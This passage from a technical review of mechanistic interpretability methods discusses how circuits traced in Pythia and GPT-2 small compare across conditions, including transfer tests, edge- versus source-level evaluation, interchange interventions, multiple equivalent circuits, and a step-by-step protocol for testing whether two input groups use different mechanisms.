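In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rarer bands' circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

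They repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, with subjects from different frequency bands, and the results fit this explanation. Circuits again transferred well, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better in the opposite direction. Tracing circuits of the same size for every frequency band in the copying task would test the explanation directly.

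In the test with the universal core, the added edges raised accuracy slightly more on their own band than on the others, by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced the missing activity with zeros. But zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. When they used averages instead, the advantage grew to about seven points in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B but was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that any specialisation is small.

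Word frequency did affect when the model reached its final prediction. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer, the final prediction appeared 61% to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78% to 90% for rare words. The same edges can therefore serve both kinds of word even though the model processes the two kinds of word differently.

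### Keeping edges or keeping components

An evaluation of a circuit also depends on which connections count as part of it. Suppose head U sends its output to heads V, W and Z, and the traced circuit includes only the edge from U to V. An edge-level evaluation gives V the clean output of U and gives W and Z the corrupted version. A source-level evaluation gives all three the clean output, because U has at least one edge in the circuit.

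Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core at both the edge level and the source level. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, its accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 85 points higher at the source level, so nearly all of its apparent success came from connections that ACDC had not selected. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model.

A source-level evaluation is useful for testing whether a set of components is enough when they keep their usual connections, but it is much less suitable for testing whether two sets of edges are interchangeable. If both circuits include most of the important heads, restoring all of those heads' connections gives the model nearly the same information in both cases. Each circuit will then seem to work on the other's inputs, regardless of which edges the tracing method chose.

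### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether the model represents rare and common words in compatible ways. They ran two copying prompts with different targets, copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model then predicted the first prompt's target.

In the four larger models, the swap worked at least 94% of the time when the prompts came from different bands, and success rates were within 0.4 points of these when the prompts came from the same band. Swapping in the first three layers never changed the answer to the other prompt's target, so the method's success depends on where it is applied.

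In every model, the best results came from swaps in one of the last three layers. By that point, the residual stream may already contain the finished answer, so a swap could succeed even if two different mechanisms had produced the answers, as long as they wrote them in the same format. A successful swap in these layers is therefore good evidence that the answers share a format, but weaker evidence that the same mechanism produced them.

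Copying a sequence usually depends on heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads that find the earlier match and copy the token after it. Both kinds were over-represented in the universal core of the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, the core included all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern.

### A task with two known rules

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and output the last token's partner from a memorised table.

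Seven of the models learned both rules. The researchers then checked, without tracing any circuits, whether the rules used different parts of the network. In six models, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but spared the memorised rule, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

In the same analysis of these six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had one of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes. The edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other, and on average made it slightly worse. The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist.

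The two rules are very different, since one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks, so the control doesn't show that the analysis would detect two mechanisms that use the same heads but send different signals between them. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt at once, so it could miss a difference in the positions at which the model uses that edge.

### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

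The copying circuits differed because of chance and small changes in the input. Chen and colleagues instead searched for circuits that were as different as possible. Their method learns which edges to keep by balancing several goals. The circuit should give the right answer with every other edge set to zero, it should have few edges, and the rest of the model should fail without it. The method then searches again with a penalty on the edges that the first circuit used.

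The table shows results for three tasks in GPT-2 small. The model chooses between forms such as "herself" and "himself" in the grammar tests, and completes the documentation of a Python function in the coding task.

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Jaccard index of edges | Jaccard index of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% and 100% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Grammar tests | 96.8% and 92.6% | 0.05 | 0.67 |
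| Python documentation | 98.9% and 100% | 0.11 | 0.93 |

For each of six grammar tests, the two circuits had an overlap index of 0.05 to 0.08 for edges and 0.49 to 0.72 for components. The circuits in each pair therefore share many heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently.

The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. This overlap is small, but it is about twice the 46 edges that random sets of these sizes would share. The penalty accounts for much of the separation. Without it, searches from different random starting points gave pairs with an index of 0.19 to 0.26. The low figures show how different two working circuits can be, but a typical pair overlaps more.

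### Does the intact model use both circuits?

A subgraph that can do a task alone may not be one the model normally relies on. Setting the other 96% of the edges to zero creates conditions that never occur in an ordinary run, and the search can select a subgraph that works only under those conditions.

Chen and colleagues reply that their alternative circuits are already active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which contribute mainly after other heads fail. They report that removing either IOI circuit lowers accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between the two names.

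That result is partial evidence against there being two independent circuits. Removing the first circuit removes only the 96 edges it shares with the second, leaving 93% of the second in place. If the second circuit could do the task with the rest of the model active, the answer should depend on the first circuit only through those shared edges. An experimenter could test this by removing the first circuit except for the shared edges. If accuracy recovered, the second circuit could do the task while the other edges were active; otherwise, it works only when most of the model is switched off. The search also favours circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the low accuracy is not independent evidence that the model normally relies on them.

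A much smaller circuit illustrates the problem. Chen and colleagues found it by intersecting many IOI circuits and searching what was left. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it ranks the right name higher 86.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had found that this head pushes down the right name in the intact model. The three-edge circuit keeps only the head's value input, which determines what it copies, and drops the two inputs that determine where it attends. The head should then attend equally to every token and push down each name in proportion to how often it occurs, so it would push down the wrong name more because that name occurs twice. This probably explains why the circuit succeeds, and it would mean that the circuit reaches the right answer in a way the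 intact model does not.

Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. These results are hard to explain if the edges work as a chain, because removing one edge should then be enough to lower accuracy.

The number of alternative circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used a second search method on IOI, once with a score based only on the right answer and once with a score based on the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The least similar pair of circuits had a similarity index of 0.06 with the first score and 0.34 with the second. Fewer subgraphs can match the whole distribution than can choose between two names, but an index of 0.34 is still far from a unique circuit.

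The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. If each edge makes a roughly fixed contribution to the output, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A network has so many subsets of edges that two of them may add up to nearly the same output.

The proof guarantees such a pair only if there are more subsets than distinguishable patterns of output. Counting one removable edge for each head and MLP block, as the proof does, gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. A dataset of 1,000 prompts with only two distinguishable outputs each allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. The argument therefore makes several circuits plausible but cannot guarantee them on a dataset of that size. It also assumes fixed contributions, which is doubtful when isolating a circuit removes most of the network.

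### Every circuit in a very small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. They ran each subgraph alone and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". On average, 536 different descriptions of a circuit were consistent with its neurons' activity, so one circuit could support many accounts of how the network computes its answer.

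Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by an edge that does nothing, and a circuit that works alone may not be what the full network uses. Méloux and colleagues partly avoided the second problem with another search, which started from two possible algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for neurons whose activity could stand for the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which change the network's internal states. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for both algorithms, so even this test did not identify a single algorithm.

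The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to having a unique circuit.

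These networks are far simpler than language models, and exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs, so the tests are easy for an explanation to pass. Testing a circuit on more kinds of input and more of the model's behaviour should rule out some alternatives, as it did for the IOI circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. To predict or control one behaviour, they can use any circuit that does so reliably. But showing that two inputs use different mechanisms takes more evidence than finding a different circuit for each.

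### Why some studies find different mechanisms

Other experiments give better evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants and found seven in which each variant's circuit failed on the other's prompts. Franco and colleagues found that the same Name Mover Head receives different signals on ABBA and BABA prompts.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found a similar dependence on order in Pythia-410M. They gave the model prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and asked it for one of two words. They measured how the model's preference between the words changed as the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. For each of four symbol orderings, they selected the attention heads that best accounted for this change.

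They then took eight heads selected for one ordering and tested them on another by setting them to their average activity from the other count. A score of 1 means this reproduced the whole effect, and 0 means it came no closer than doing nothing. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so some sets of heads worked well on a new ordering and others failed badly.

The score divides the error by the size of the original effect, so it is more sensitive to error when the effect is weak. In the main experiment, the effect was 0.24 logits when all the Bs came first and 3.18 when the order was random, so the same error would count about 13 times as heavily in the first case. The prompts have no correct answer, so the results may not carry over to tasks that the model learned to solve.

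These studies and the copying experiment disagree less than they seem to, because they varied different things. Replacing rare words with common ones doesn't change any step of the copying rule. Switching from ABBA to BABA changes which cues can pick out the answer, and reordering the Bs and Cs also changes which symbols come last.

The two studies also use different units. Bayat Makou and colleagues recorded only whether an edge belongs to a circuit, while Franco and colleagues also recorded the signal it carries. The copying experiment could therefore have missed a difference if rare and common words sent different signals along the same edges. Even if Franco and colleagues' signals differed between two frequency bands, a test of function would still have to show whether that difference matters.

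Rai and colleagues interpreted one-way transfer as a possible sign that one mechanism includes the other, while Bayat Makou and colleagues suggested circuit size as an explanation. Rai and colleagues kept the same share of edges for every variant, so size can't explain their results in the same way, but noisy traces might.

The copying experiment scored circuits by counting correct answers, a count that can stay the same when the model becomes less confident, whereas Rai and colleagues used faithfulness, which can reveal a partial loss. Scoring the copying circuits by the target's logit as well would show whether transfer between bands is as complete as it appears from the accuracies.

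### A protocol for comparing two conditions

The following steps apply to any two groups of inputs, A and B, such as two name orders or two languages.

1. **Measure the noise within each condition.** Draw at least three separate samples of prompts from A and trace a circuit on each, then do the same for B. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five samples for models with a billion parameters or more. If circuits from the same condition have a Jaccard index of 0.4, an index of 0.4 between A and B is no sign of a difference.

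2. **Compare A and B with that noise level.** Use the same method, corruption and circuit size for both. An index clearly below the noise level shows that the condition affects which edges the method selects. It doesn't yet show that those edges do different work. For the next steps, keep the edges that appear in most of a condition's circuits.

3. **Evaluate the circuits by their edges.** Check that each circuit works on new prompts from its own condition when only its selected edges carry clean values. If a circuit works only at the source level, the traced edges are incomplete, and its failure on the other condition would mean little.

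4. **Run the transfer test in both directions.** Compare each borrowed circuit with the condition's own circuit, and compare the shortfall with the shortfall between samples from one condition. Success both ways supports interchangeable circuits. Failure both ways supports different mechanisms. If transfer works in only one direction, repeat the test with larger circuits and new samples before concluding that one condition needs an extra step.

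5. **Remove the shared core and each exclusive part from the intact model.** Compare each removal with random sets that have the same number of edges, in the same layers and between the same kinds of component. Also remove the two exclusive parts together, in case they are substitutes.

6. **Include a case with a known difference.** Run the same steps on two conditions that an independent experiment has already separated, preferably in the same model. If the analysis finds no difference there, its failure to find one between A and B is uninformative.

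Li and colleagues used a control like the one in step 5, but with heads instead of edges. They selected eight heads using prompts made of symbols, then removed those heads while the model judged which of two statements had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

The removals can have several results:

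| What happens in the intact model | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the shared core damages both conditions more than the random sets do | Both conditions depend on the core, though it may receive different signals in each |
| Removing A's exclusive part damages only A, and removing B's damages only B | Each condition depends on work that the other doesn't need |
| Removing either exclusive part damages both conditions equally | The parts do general work, and the tracing method divided it between the circuits |
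| Neither removal alone has much effect, but removing both parts damages both conditions | The parts are substitutes |
| No removal of an exclusive part does more damage than the random sets | The exclusive edges are probably noise, or other edges can replace them |

If comparing edges reveals no difference, the analyst may still need to compare signals or token positions. For the two name orders in GPT-2 small, ABBA and BABA, an experimenter could remove only the "second item" signal from the input to head 9 of layer 9. Suppose the logit difference then fell on BABA prompts but not on ABBA prompts, and removing a random signal of the same size had no such effect. This would mean that the head depends on different information in the two orders, even though it belongs to both circuits.
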